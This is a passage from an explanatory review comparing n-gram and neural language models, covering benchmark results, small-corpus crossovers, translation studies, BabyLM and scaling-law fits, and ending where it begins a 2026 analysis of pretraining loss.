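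The last column gives results for a network with an added layer of small subnetworks, called experts. Each word passed through only four experts, so the network could store far more information with almost the same amount of computation per word. With 65,536 experts, it was 0.65 bits ahead of Kneser-Ney on 100 billion words of news, while the ordinary network was 0.05 bits behind.

Even this lead was smaller than the 0.81 bits measured on 10 billion words. The number of experts does not explain the decline, because no other number the researchers tried gave better results on either amount of data. But all these networks used little computation per word and made only one pass through the text, so more computation might have preserved more of the lead.

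### What changed in 2016

In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues trained LSTMs on the One Billion Word Benchmark for up to three weeks on 32 GPUs. Their best single network had a perplexity of 30.0, compared with 51.3 for the earlier hybrid. The network used no n-gram features, and its lead over the Kneser-Ney 5-gram was 1.17 bits per word, nearly three times the hybrid's lead. It had about 1 billion parameters, while the 5-gram had 1.8 billion and the hybrid 20 billion.

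Several changes contributed:

- **Size.** An LSTM with 512 units reached 54.1 and one with 2,048 units reached 43.7. The best networks had two layers of 8,192 units.
- **Gates.** A plain recurrent network was about 5 points of perplexity worse than an LSTM of similar size.
- **Dropout.** This method switches off random parts of the network during training, so that it relies less on memorised details. In one large LSTM, it cut perplexity from 37.9 to 32.2. Even with 0.8 billion words, networks could fit the training text too closely.
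- **Sampling.** During training, the network compared the correct words with 8,192 randomly chosen ones instead of the whole vocabulary, which cut the work of the output layer about a hundredfold.
- **Spelling.** Computing each input word's vector from its letters improved perplexity only from 30.6 to 30.0, but needed far fewer parameters.

The n-gram model had become almost unnecessary in mixtures. Ten LSTMs together reached a perplexity of 26.1, and adding the Kneser-Ney 5-gram lowered this to 25.1, a gain of 0.06 bits. A year earlier, adding the 5-gram to recurrent networks had lowered perplexity from about 68 to the low forties. The record of 23.7 still included a count-based model, Shazeer and colleagues' skip-gram model. It contributed 0.14 bits, so counts still provided some information that ten large networks had not captured.

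The weakness on rare words also disappeared. Jozefowicz and colleagues divided the words of the held-out text into 25 groups by frequency. Their best LSTM beat the 5-gram in every group, and its lead was particularly large on rare words. The LSTM had used up to 96 times as much GPU time as the networks in the one-week test. Its design also differed, so training time may not fully explain the improvement.

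Even when training time was short, the n-gram model did not always win. With 32 GPUs, an LSTM of 2,048 units reached a perplexity of 60 after one hour and beat the hybrid's 51.3 within two. The Kneser-Ney model took three hours to train on 100 ordinary processors. Once trained, however, an n-gram model takes far less computation to use. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* reports that a 5-gram needs about ten operations to predict a word, while an LSTM close to the best one needs 151 million.

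These results ended the dispute for large corpora because they removed the main practical reason for preferring n-gram models, which was that neural networks had to be trained on less text. On Google's news corpus, ten times as much text improved the Kneser-Ney model by 0.57 bits. At that rate, a 5-gram would need more than a hundred times as much text to make up the LSTM's lead of 1.17 bits, even if the LSTM got no more text. By 2017, networks could be trained on 100 billion words, so anyone with enough GPUs no longer had to choose between more text and a better model.

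## Whether neural models needed large data to win

Claim (b), that neural models win only when training data is large, has to be tested on corpora of a few million words or less. By 2012, a recurrent network trained on about a million words of English had beaten the Kneser-Ney 5-gram, and later networks widened the lead without more training text. Count-based models did win some comparisons on small corpora, typically when the network's settings suited a much larger corpus, the language had very many word forms, or the training text was under about half a million words.

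### A million words of the *Wall Street Journal*

The Penn Treebank corpus, as language modellers use it, has 930,000 words of training text and 82,000 words of test text. The vocabulary is 10,000 words, and one unknown-word symbol replaces everything else. Many groups prepared the text in exactly the same way, so their results are comparable over many years. Mikolov collected the results up to 2012:

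| Model | Perplexity | Lead over the 5-gram, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 141.2 | – |
| Two feedforward networks | 140.2 and 141.8 | 0.01 and −0.01 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram with a cache | 125.7 | 0.17 |
| Recurrent network | 124.7 | 0.18 |
| 20 recurrent networks, averaged | 102.1 | 0.47 |

The feedforward networks only tied with the 5-gram, and adding a cache to the 5-gram helped almost as much as replacing it with a recurrent network. These single-model results don't rule out a mild version of claim (b). But the networks had learned things that the 5-gram's counts did not capture. Mixing the better feedforward network with the 5-gram lowered the perplexity to 116.7. When Mikolov mixed all the available models and tuned their weights, the recurrent networks received 63% of the total weight, the 5-gram with a cache received 8%, and the plain 5-gram received none.

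Overfitting was the main obstacle on a corpus this small. A large network can memorise much of a 930,000-word text, which worsens its predictions on new text, so researchers had to keep their networks small. Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, found a way to apply dropout to LSTMs. Their LSTM without dropout had a perplexity of 114.5, and dropout let them train a much larger one that reached 78.4.

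In 2017, two groups reached perplexities below 60 with LSTMs. Merity, Keskar and Socher reached 57.3 in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, mainly by applying dropout in more places and changing the training algorithm. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom reached 58.3 in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* by searching automatically for good settings. The neural lead over the 5-gram had grown from 0.18 bits to 1.3 on the same 930,000 words of training text. Part of the improvement came from replacing simple recurrent networks with LSTMs, but the fall from 78 to below 60 came largely from better training.

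A longer memory explains little of the neural lead on this corpus. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) describes an LSTM that reads only the previous eight words, like a 9-gram model. It matched an LSTM without this limit, and its perplexity was 34% below that of a Kneser-Ney model, a lead of 0.6 bits. Increasing the Kneser-Ney model's context from four words to eight left its perplexity at 143.

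Both models predict from the same eight words, so they have the same theoretical limit, and the network's lead must come from a lower estimation error. Claim (b) suggests the opposite. Sharing information between similar words should help most when the counts are poor, provided the network can learn which words are similar from so little text.

### Fifty languages with 40,000 sentences each

The best evidence for claim (b) comes from other languages. In *Show Some Love to Your n-grams*, Shareghi, Gerz and colleagues (2019) compared n-gram and neural models on 50 languages, with about 40,000 sentences per language, roughly the size of the Penn Treebank. They objected that researchers kept comparing new networks with n-gram methods from the 1990s, and included two newer n-gram methods. The first extends modified Kneser-Ney smoothing from three discounts to five. The second, related to the model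 Botha used for compound words, is a Bayesian model with no fixed limit on context length.

The model with five discounts beat a standard LSTM in 42 of the 50 languages, and the Bayesian model beat it in 48. In 26 languages, even ordinary Kneser-Ney smoothing was enough. The table gives average perplexities for four types of language:

| Type of language | Test words not seen in training | Kneser-Ney | Five discounts | Bayesian | LSTM | Character-aware LSTM |
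|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating: words rarely change form (Vietnamese) | 4.6% | 456 | 374 | 332 | 392 | 326 |
| Fusional: one ending carries several meanings (Russian) | 8.8% | 873 | 729 | 661 | 969 | 618 |
| Introflexive: vowels change inside the word (Arabic) | 11.7% | 1,800 | 1,501 | 1,354 | 2,104 | 1,386 |
| Agglutinative: many endings in a row (Finnish) | 13.2% | 1,965 | 1,665 | 1,510 | 3,164 | 1,727 |

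The LSTM fell furthest behind the model with five discounts in agglutinative languages, where words have the most forms. The gap was 0.93 bits there, compared with 0.07 bits in isolating languages. In English, the LSTM had a lower perplexity (494) than ordinary Kneser-Ney smoothing (553) but a higher one than the model with five discounts (454). A stronger baseline changed the result, as it had in Goodman's comparison with Bengio's network.

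A word-level LSTM learns a separate vector for each form of a word. In Finnish, "talo" (house), "talossa" (in the house) and "talosta" (out of the house) start as three unrelated random vectors, and training hardly changes the vector of a form that occurs only once or twice. The network can share information between similar words only after it has learned that they are similar, and a corpus of 40,000 sentences has too few examples of most Finnish forms for it to learn this.

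The character-aware LSTM computes the vector of each context word from its letters, so the vectors for "talossa" and "talo" start out close together. It beat the standard LSTM in all 50 languages and cut the average perplexity by 40%. It also beat the n-gram model with five discounts in 43 languages, while the standard LSTM had lost to that model in 42. Changing how the LSTM represents context words therefore reversed the result without any more training text.

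The Bayesian model came closer, with an average perplexity of 847 compared with 878 for the character-aware network. Another network, which used more information about parts of words, reached 781 and lost to the Bayesian model in only eight languages.

### How each model treats unseen words

Comparisons like this depend on how the models handle test words that did not appear in the training text. Kneser-Ney smoothing needs no special rule for them. A new word has a count of zero after every context, so its probability comes entirely from what the discounts set aside. If the new word is part of the context, the model uses only the context words that follow it.

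A word-level network has no vector for a new word. Researchers therefore often replace rare words in the training text, and unseen words in the test text, with a single symbol, as in the Penn Treebank. Shareghi and colleagues argue that this puts n-gram models at a disadvantage, because Kneser-Ney smoothing usually sets its discounts from the rarest items:

d = n₁ / (n₁ + 2n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of distinct items that occur once and twice. If researchers replace every word that occurs fewer than three times, both numbers are zero for single words, so the formula doesn't work at that level. In these experiments, this raised the 5-gram's average perplexity by 11%, or 0.15 bits.

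Shareghi and colleagues therefore kept every word. Their n-gram and neural models still treated unseen words differently, which could matter a great deal in a language like Finnish, where 17.6% of the test words were unseen. If one model gave each of these words half the probability that another did, this alone would raise its average loss by 0.18 bits per word.

Shareghi and colleagues also trained on parliamentary proceedings in Finnish, Czech and Dutch, with corpora about ten times as large. This time the neural models did better, with perplexities as low as half those of the n-gram models. The type of text changed along with the amount, and the researchers call the second test less challenging, so the apparent crossover between 40,000 and 400,000 sentences may not be due to the amount of data alone. The neural models took about 15,000 times as long to train, so with equal computing time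 the n-gram models might well have kept their lead.

### The same dispute in translation

Translation researchers argued over a similar claim when neural systems began to replace phrase-based systems, which used n-gram language models. A neural translation system works much like a neural language model, predicting the translation one word at a time, but it also reads the source sentence.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system on English text with Spanish translations, from about 0.4 million English words to 385.7 million:

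| English words in the training text | BLEU, phrase-based | BLEU, neural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system overtook the phrase-based one at about 15 million words. On the full training set, it also beat the 30.4 scored by a phrase-based system with an extra language model trained on 2 billion words. But on the smallest set, its output was unrelated to the input. For example, it translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into Spanish that means "A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". Koehn and Knowles concluded that neural translation could not "get off the ground" with a few million words or fewer.

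They had used the same kind of network, with mostly default settings, at every size. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that these settings were the problem, since researchers had chosen them for large corpora. They took 3.2 million words of TED talks, translated from German into English, and repeatedly halved the training set until only 100,000 words remained. Starting from settings close to those of Koehn and Knowles, they made one change after another:

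| System | BLEU, 100,000 words | BLEU, 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural, original settings | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| + dropout and four other common improvements | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| + vocabulary cut from 14,000 word pieces to 2,000 | 12.1 | – |
| + smaller batches of text per training step | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| + much more dropout, including of whole words | 15.9 | 33.6 |
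| + other tuning | 16.6 | 32.8 |

With the original settings, the neural system was still slightly behind at 3.2 million words, which fits the earlier result. The tuned system was ahead at every size tested, so tuning moved the crossover on the same text from above 3.2 million words to below 100,000, a factor of at least 32. But the lead at 100,000 words was only 0.7 BLEU points, and the phrase-based system might win on less text.

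The same settings also worked on a second pair of languages. With about 90,000 Korean sentences and their English translations, the phrase-based system scored 6.6, the original neural system 2.9 and the tuned one 10.4.

Cutting the vocabulary helped for the same reason that letters helped with Finnish. With 14,000 word pieces and 100,000 words of text, many pieces occur only a few times, too rarely for the network to learn good vectors for them. A smaller vocabulary has shorter pieces, which occur more often. The extra dropout made it harder for the network to memorise its few training sentences.

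These translation systems differ from language models in many ways, so the crossovers don't apply directly to language models. But the dispute shows that people can easily mistake an effect of the chosen settings for a general rule about how much data neural models need. Sennrich and Zhang describe Koehn and Knowles's crossover as above 100 million words, although Koehn and Knowles put it at about 15 million.

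### BabyLM and the words a child hears

Since 2023, interest in how children learn language has led researchers to train many new models on small corpora. The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on a child-sized amount of text. Its two standard tracks allow up to 10 million and 100 million words, and the 2026 edition adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

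The winning entries have been neural, and most are variants of the transformer. They were also trained with many passes over their small corpora. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, note that the first two editions of the competition set no limit on the number of passes and later ones allow at most ten. Repeated passes let a network learn more from the same text but require more computation.

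BabyLM results are a limited test of claim (b), because the main scores come from grammar tests. The best-known test, *BLiMP* (2019), has 67,000 pairs of sentences, and a model is right about a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the original comparison, a 5-gram model had the lowest overall accuracy and did poorly in every category. But *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* criticises BLiMP's sentences, which a program generated from templates, as often implausible and too similar in structure. Păpușoi and Nisioi (2025) tested n-gram models, LSTMs and a previous BabyLM winner in *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM*. A baseline that used only word frequencies scored surprisingly well, which led them to a flaw in the evaluation software.

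In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) also report perplexities on corpora of BabyLM size. They trained transformers, LSTMs and Kneser-Ney 5-grams on a mixture of speech to children, film subtitles, stories and other simple text. All three used the same word pieces, so the losses below are per piece, not per word.

| Training words | Perplexity, 5-gram | Perplexity, LSTM | Perplexity, transformer | Transformer's lead in bits |
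|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 251.6 | 160.5 | 139.0 | 0.86 |
| 30 million | 199.0 | 110.9 | 92.6 | 1.10 |
| 50 million | 185.5 | 95.2 | 78.4 | 1.24 |
| 100 million | 89.7 | 42.0 | 30.0 | 1.58 |

At 10 million words, both neural models are far ahead of the 5-gram. The lead appears to grow with the data, but each row has its own word pieces and test text. The largest corpus also contains much more written material, including 22 million words of very simple AI-generated stories. The trend may therefore have little to do with the amount of text.

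The transformer's advantage would have looked small on the same study's grammar tests alone. After training on a version of the 10-million-word corpus without the most helpful example sentences, the transformer got 63.6% of the pairs right on average and the 5-gram got 60.4%, although their losses differed by 0.93 bits.

The neural lead was smaller in *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), which used transcripts of conversations with children. The 5-gram had a perplexity of 24.4, compared with 20.1 for LSTMs and 19.7 for transformers, so the neural models led by about 0.3 bits. Speech to young children is short and repetitive, so a longer context or better word vectors probably help less.

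### Where the 5-gram still wins

If neural models already win at 10 million words, any crossover must occur with less data. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, looked for one using transcripts of recordings from cameras that young children wore at home. They trained small transformers and Kneser-Ney 5-grams on eight amounts of text, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words. They repeated the experiment on text that a language model had written to imitate conversations with a two-year-old.

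The larger of their two transformers overtook the 5-gram between 800,000 and 1.6 million words of the home recordings. Feng and Frank then tried seven other combinations of settings and used separate text to choose among them. The best combination usually had the most dropout, the strongest penalty on large weights and 40 passes through the text instead of 20. The original settings were not the best in any of the 20 cases. Tuning lowered the crossover to between 400,000 and 800,000 words. On the artificial conversations, it was between 200,000 and 400,000.

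Unseen words complicate this test too, but in the other direction. The 5-gram treats all unseen words as one symbol, so it only has to predict that some unknown word will come next. The transformer reads word pieces and has to predict the full spelling. Scoring both models on every word therefore favours the 5-gram, so Feng and Frank scored them only on words in the training text. In most cases this did not change the range in which the crossover fell, but for one set of fully trained models, scoring every word would have moved it from between 800,000 and 1.6 million words to between 1.6 and 3.2 million.

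The transformer also had the advantage of using context from before the current utterance and information about who was speaking, which the 5-gram could not use. The 5-gram also lacked the improvements that helped so much in the 50-language test, so the best n-gram model might remain competitive up to a somewhat larger amount of training data.

This supports a weak form of claim (b). With less than a few hundred thousand words of everyday speech to train on, n-gram models did better than every transformer Feng and Frank tried. But the crossover comes at less text than the Penn Treebank contains, an amount nobody in this dispute would have called large.

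### Bigrams against models with billions of parameters

Some very large neural models still lose to very simple counts. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *Goldfish*, trained small transformers for 350 languages, one language at a time, on the equivalent of between 5 megabytes and 1 gigabyte of English text (roughly 1 million to 200 million tokens). As a baseline, they built bigram models from the same text, with Stupid Backoff instead of Kneser-Ney smoothing. They then compared both with multilingual models on held-out sentences:

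| Neural model | Parameters | Languages in which the bigram model did better |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 20 of 46 |
| XGLM | 4.5 billion | 24 of 102 |
| MaLA-500 | 10 billion | 11 of 175 |
| XGLM, mostly widely used languages | 7.5 billion | 0 of 30 |
| Goldfish | up to 0.125 billion | 0 of 202 |

BLOOM was trained on 1.6 terabytes of text, but only 0.07 megabytes were in Akan, a language with about 8 million native speakers. XGLM's training data had more than 7,000 times as much Norwegian as Quechua, although Quechua has more native speakers. Text in other languages can help a little, but evidently not enough to make up for such a shortage. The bigram models often had far more text in the language being tested, so their wins don't show that they learn better from the same data.

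The comparison with the Goldfish models is fairer because they were trained on the same text as the bigrams. They outperformed the bigrams in every language. But a bigram model with such crude smoothing is a weak baseline, and a Kneser-Ney 5-gram would have been much harder to beat in the languages with only about a million tokens.

### What sets the crossover

The amount of text at which neural models overtook count-based ones varied by a factor of more than a hundred:

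| Comparison | Neural model overtakes at |
|---|---|
| English to Spanish, default settings (Koehn and Knowles) | about 15 million words |
| German to English, original settings (Sennrich and Zhang) | more than 3.2 million |
| German to English, tuned | less than 100,000 |
| Home recordings, original settings (Feng and Frank) | 800,000 to 1.6 million |
| Home recordings, tuned | 400,000 to 800,000 |
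| Artificial conversations, tuned | 200,000 to 400,000 |

The neural model's settings had the largest effect on whether it beat an n-gram model on a small corpus. A network with too little dropout or too large a vocabulary has a high estimation error there, but these choices matter less with more text. Kneser-Ney smoothing works fairly well at any corpus size with almost no tuning, so researchers who reused their usual network settings on a small corpus gave the n-gram model an advantage that had little to do with the amount of data.

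Once the settings are right, the number of words in the training text matters less than how often each unit recurs. A million words of Finnish contain far more rare word forms than a million words of English, so a network that treats each form as unrelated to the others needs more Finnish text to do equally well. Splitting words into smaller pieces or building word vectors from letters gives the network more examples of each unit, which reduces the amount of text it needs to overtake an n-gram model.

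Even with good settings, the crossover depends on the opponent, as the English result in the 50-language test illustrates.

Claim (b) is therefore wrong about language models if "large" means more than a few million words. A network trained from random weights probably does need some minimum amount of text to beat a good n-gram model, but for English that minimum now appears to be well under a million words.

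## Scaling laws and whether a better model keeps its lead

A model's learning curve plots its loss against the amount of training text. The shapes of two models' curves determine how far apart they will be with a thousand times as much text. Since 2017, researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to the learning curves of neural models. Most are power laws, in which every tenfold increase in data, model size or computing power cuts the reducible part of the loss by the same percentage. If such a formula holds, three numbers for each model are enough to predict whether a lead vanishes, levels off or grows, but those numbers have proved harder to measure than the early papers suggested.

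### Three regions of a learning curve

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues used about 50 years of GPU time to measure learning curves for four kinds of task, including language modelling. They split each training set into portions, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best network size for each. The network therefore grew with the text, as it had in Mikolov's test on 37 million words.

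They described a learning curve with three regions:

- In the small-data region, the model does no better than guessing.
- In the power-law region, the loss is A · D^(−α), where D is the amount of training data and A and α are constants. This is a straight line if both axes are logarithmic, and the exponent α is its steepness.
- In the irreducible-error region, the curve flattens out at a floor, which includes the entropy of the data.

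None of their real tasks reached the floor. They saw it only in toy problems.

They trained word-level models on between 0.1% and 40% of the One Billion Word Benchmark, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The exponent was 0.066, so ten times as much text lowers the loss by 14%, and halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would mean that four times or twice as much data halves the loss.

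The exponent hardly depended on the type of network. Hestness and colleagues compared two-layer and four-layer LSTMs with a recurrent highway network, which has a different internal structure, and the three curves were almost parallel. The extra LSTM layers made results about 1.5% worse. In models that predicted one character at a time, switching the training algorithm from stochastic gradient descent to Adam lowered the curve by about 5% but changed the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095.

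Hestness and colleagues concluded that better model designs shift the learning curve down without making it steeper. If so, researchers could compare designs on small training sets and expect the same relative gains on large ones. Banko and Brill had warned in 2001 that results from small training sets might not hold on large ones, after the ranking of their learning methods changed between a million and a billion words.

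The finding is narrow in scope because all the word-level networks were recurrent and no n-gram model was tested. The benchmark's sentences are also in random order, so a design that makes better use of distant text could gain little from it. The straight lines depended partly on tuning. When the word models began to fall behind the trend at 10% of the benchmark, the researchers searched harder for good settings, which usually closed much of the gap.

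In speech recognition, by contrast, a fixed-size network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at about 860 hours. The advantage of Mikolov's small networks over n-gram models had similarly shrunk as training data grew.

### Adding model size and a floor

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the measurements to transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted a separate power law relating loss to each resource, with an exponent of 0.095 for data, 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for computing power. Doubling the text lowered the loss by about 6% and doubling the parameters by about 5%, as long as the other resource was plentiful. If either stayed fixed, increasing the other helped less and less. Wide, shallow transformers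 did about as well as narrow, deep ones with the same number of parameters.

They also trained LSTMs on the same text with the same 1,024-token context. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. The transformer's advantage therefore came from using more of the preceding text. This may be why the choice of network made so little difference in Hestness and colleagues' experiments, where the models processed single sentences.

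Kaplan and colleagues' formulas have no floor, although they noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues added one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the error from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the error from limited data. The last two terms correspond roughly to approximation error and estimation error.

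Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, list the fitted constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The loss is in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). For a network with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text, the three terms are 1.69, 0.35 and 0.54. Ten times as much text reduces the last term to 0.28, but only a larger network can reduce the second.

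### Why the constants keep changing

These formulas are now mainly of historical interest, because later work has revised both their constants and the advice based on them. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most extra computing power to train larger networks, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing the network and the training text in equal proportion. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later studies attributed Kaplan's estimate to small models, parameter counts that left out the word vectors, and a badly chosen training schedule. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced the disagreement with two-layer transformers just by changing whether the parameter count included the word vectors.

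The floor is also uncertain. A refit of Hoffmann's data gave 1.8 instead of 1.69, and fits to other collections of web text have ranged from 1.68 to 2.01. Barkeshli and colleagues recommend abandoning Hoffmann's formula because it often fits worse than the alternatives and has little theoretical support.

Leaving out the floor distorts the exponent as well. If the true curve is L = E + A · D^(−α), its slope on a logarithmic plot is

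apparent exponent = α · (L − E) / L

When the floor makes up two-thirds of the loss, a true exponent of 0.3 looks like 0.1. Barkeshli and colleagues found that omitting the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. With a separate floor for each network size, their small transformers had data exponents of about 0.5 on ordinary text, far above Kaplan's 0.095. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Kaplan and colleagues used a single large network and different text.

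The parallel lines reported in 2017 are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because two models can have the same apparent slope over a 400-fold range of data even if their floors differ.

Researchers also disagree about where the exponents come from. Cagnetta and colleagues derive them from the statistics of text, while Barkeshli and colleagues got power laws from artificial data that had no power laws in it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of the measured range. That makes extrapolation the real test. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) argued for judging a fit by how well it predicts larger runs instead of how closely it follows the points it was fitted to.

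### What happens to a lead

Suppose that a weaker model 1 and a better model 2 both follow power laws with floors. The better model's lead is

L₁ − L₂ = (E₁ − E₂) + A₁ · D^(−α₁) − A₂ · D^(−α₂)

Its fate depends on which of the constants differ:

| Floors | Exponents | Lead in bits as data grows | Text the weaker model needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Shrinks to zero | A constant multiple |
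| Same | Better model's is larger | Grows after the crossover, then shrinks to zero | A growing multiple |
| Better model's is lower | Either | Approaches the difference between the floors | Eventually, no amount is enough |

If two models have the same floor and exponent, the lead is (A₁ − A₂) · D^(−α), and the ratio of their losses above the floor stays at A₁/A₂. The lead can shrink very slowly. At an exponent of 0.066, it halves only after a 39,000-fold increase in text. Goodman's gain from replacing Katz smoothing with Kneser-Ney in a trigram model fell faster, by more than two-thirds over a 2,900-fold increase, which corresponds to an average exponent of about 0.15.

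The lead can also be measured as a saving in text. To match the better model, the weaker one needs (A₁/A₂)^(1/α) times as much text, whatever the value of D. If Hestness and colleagues' character-level curves are right, matching Adam's 5% improvement takes about 1.7 times as much text, or another 700,000 words for someone with a million and another 700 billion for someone with a trillion. Claim (a) is correct about the lead in bits, but the better method saves the same proportion of text at any D.

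When the exponents differ, the curves cross where D^(α₂ − α₁) = A₂/A₁, and the model with the steeper curve is ahead beyond that point. But if both curves approach the same floor, its lead must eventually shrink toward zero. The lead in bits is largest when the amount of data is (α₂/α₁)^(1/(α₂ − α₁)) times the crossover, a factor that can be enormous if the exponents are close. Someone who measured on only one side of this peak would see either a growing lead or a shrinking one.

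Comparisons between n-gram and neural models belong in the last row if the neural model reads a longer context and grows with the text. Barkeshli and colleagues show that if a bigram model learns by counting, its expected loss approaches the floor as E + B/D, an exponent of 1. That is steeper than the curve of any neural language model in these studies, but a bigram model still does worse on ordinary text because its floor is so high. The formula also describes a late stage, when common contexts have large counts. Even in a trillion tokens, most 5-grams appear only a few times.

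### LSTMs and transformers at different scales

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether one neural design can have a steeper scaling curve than another. They trained LSTMs and transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on web text, using the same word pieces and 128-token sequences, and tuned the learning rate separately for each type. They plotted the best loss against computation, measured in arithmetic operations, rather than the amount of training data.

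With a floor of 1.9 nats for both, the exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. Reverting four improvements made to transformers since 2017 lowered the exponent only to 0.089, and training with SGD instead of Adam also made little difference. Most improvements therefore shifted the curve with little change to its slope, as Hestness and colleagues had found, but the move from LSTMs to transformers, which they had not tested, made it steeper.

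Gundlach and colleagues measure the transformer's advantage over the LSTM as a saving in computing power, and by this measure the lead grows rapidly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the scale of 2017 models, they put the factor at about 77.

The lead in bits behaves differently. The table below is calculated from their fitted curves, in bits per word piece above the floor:

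| Arithmetic operations in training | LSTM | Transformer | Transformer's lead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.85 | 4.04 | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.16 | 3.26 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.05 | 2.13 | 0.93 | 1.44 |
| 10²² | 1.92 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 1.72 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.21 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 2.06 |

The transformer's lead over the LSTM stays between 0.8 and 0.93 bits over a million-fold increase in computing power, with a peak somewhere above 10¹⁸ operations, and then slowly declines. Throughout, the LSTM needs an ever larger multiple of the transformer's computing power to match it. The same two curves can therefore support claims that the advantage grows, hardly changes or eventually vanishes.

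Only the first two rows are close to what the experiments covered, and the rest are extrapolations. The decline at the end also depends on the assumption that all the models share the same floor. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted a floor to each type of model separately, every value was near 1.9, but the losses were still so far above it that a moderate difference would have been hard to detect. If transformers have a lower floor, their lead will level off rather than decline. Kaplan and colleagues' result for late tokens makes a lower floor plausible.

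The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. During training, their error signal reached back only 32 tokens at a time, and Gundlach and colleagues say that more thorough tuning could improve their scaling. Transformers have had years of such tuning, and the tests on small corpora showed that tuning alone can reverse a comparison.

### How much of the progress depends on scale

The researchers wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, all the changes they tested together made training only 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. The gains from Goodman's techniques had overlapped in much the same way.

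At about 10²² operations, the scale typical of 2023, their extrapolation gives a total factor of 3,360. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Hoffmann's new balance between parameters and text contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The total factor of 3,360 is very sensitive to the exponents. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the factor could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. It seems fairly safe to conclude that large gains depended on scale, but the estimate of their size seems unreliable.

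The measured efficiency gain also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers with expert subnetworks like those in Google's model for news text. The efficiency gain of this series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a factor of two relative to ordinary transformers, so by the second measure there is no yearly progress.

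### Leads that shrank

The advantage of Hoffmann's rebalancing first shrinks and then grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues took Hoffmann's formula as correct and calculated how much computing power Kaplan's recommended balance would waste. By their equation, Kaplan's balance needs 2.6 times as much computing power as Hoffmann's at 10¹⁶ operations, 1.5 times as much at 10¹⁷, almost exactly the same amount at 10¹⁹ and 3.4 times as much at 10²². Someone who measured only up to 10¹⁹ operations would have concluded that the better balance loses its advantage with scale. Hoffmann's formula has been revised, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the two recommended balances do cross at some scale and diverge after it.

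A lead can also shrink because the weaker method is tuned better. Researchers long believed that SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found SGD less stable in their own runs, but they cite a 2025 re-test by Srećković and colleagues that found a very small difference once SGD had the right settings. This shrinkage is not evidence for claim (a), which is about the amount of data.

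Google's network with 65,536 experts lost part of its lead over Kneser-Ney as the training text grew, but the network stayed the same size.

### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

All these experiments were small compared with the largest models. In November 2026, OpenAI released a much larger record, the loss of its base models, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Base models have learned to predict text but have not yet had further training for particular tasks. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed the loss as a common measure of progress that could inform shared safety standards.

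The evaluation organisation METR analysed the record two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used 13 models released since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI. They fitted two straight lines to loss against release date:

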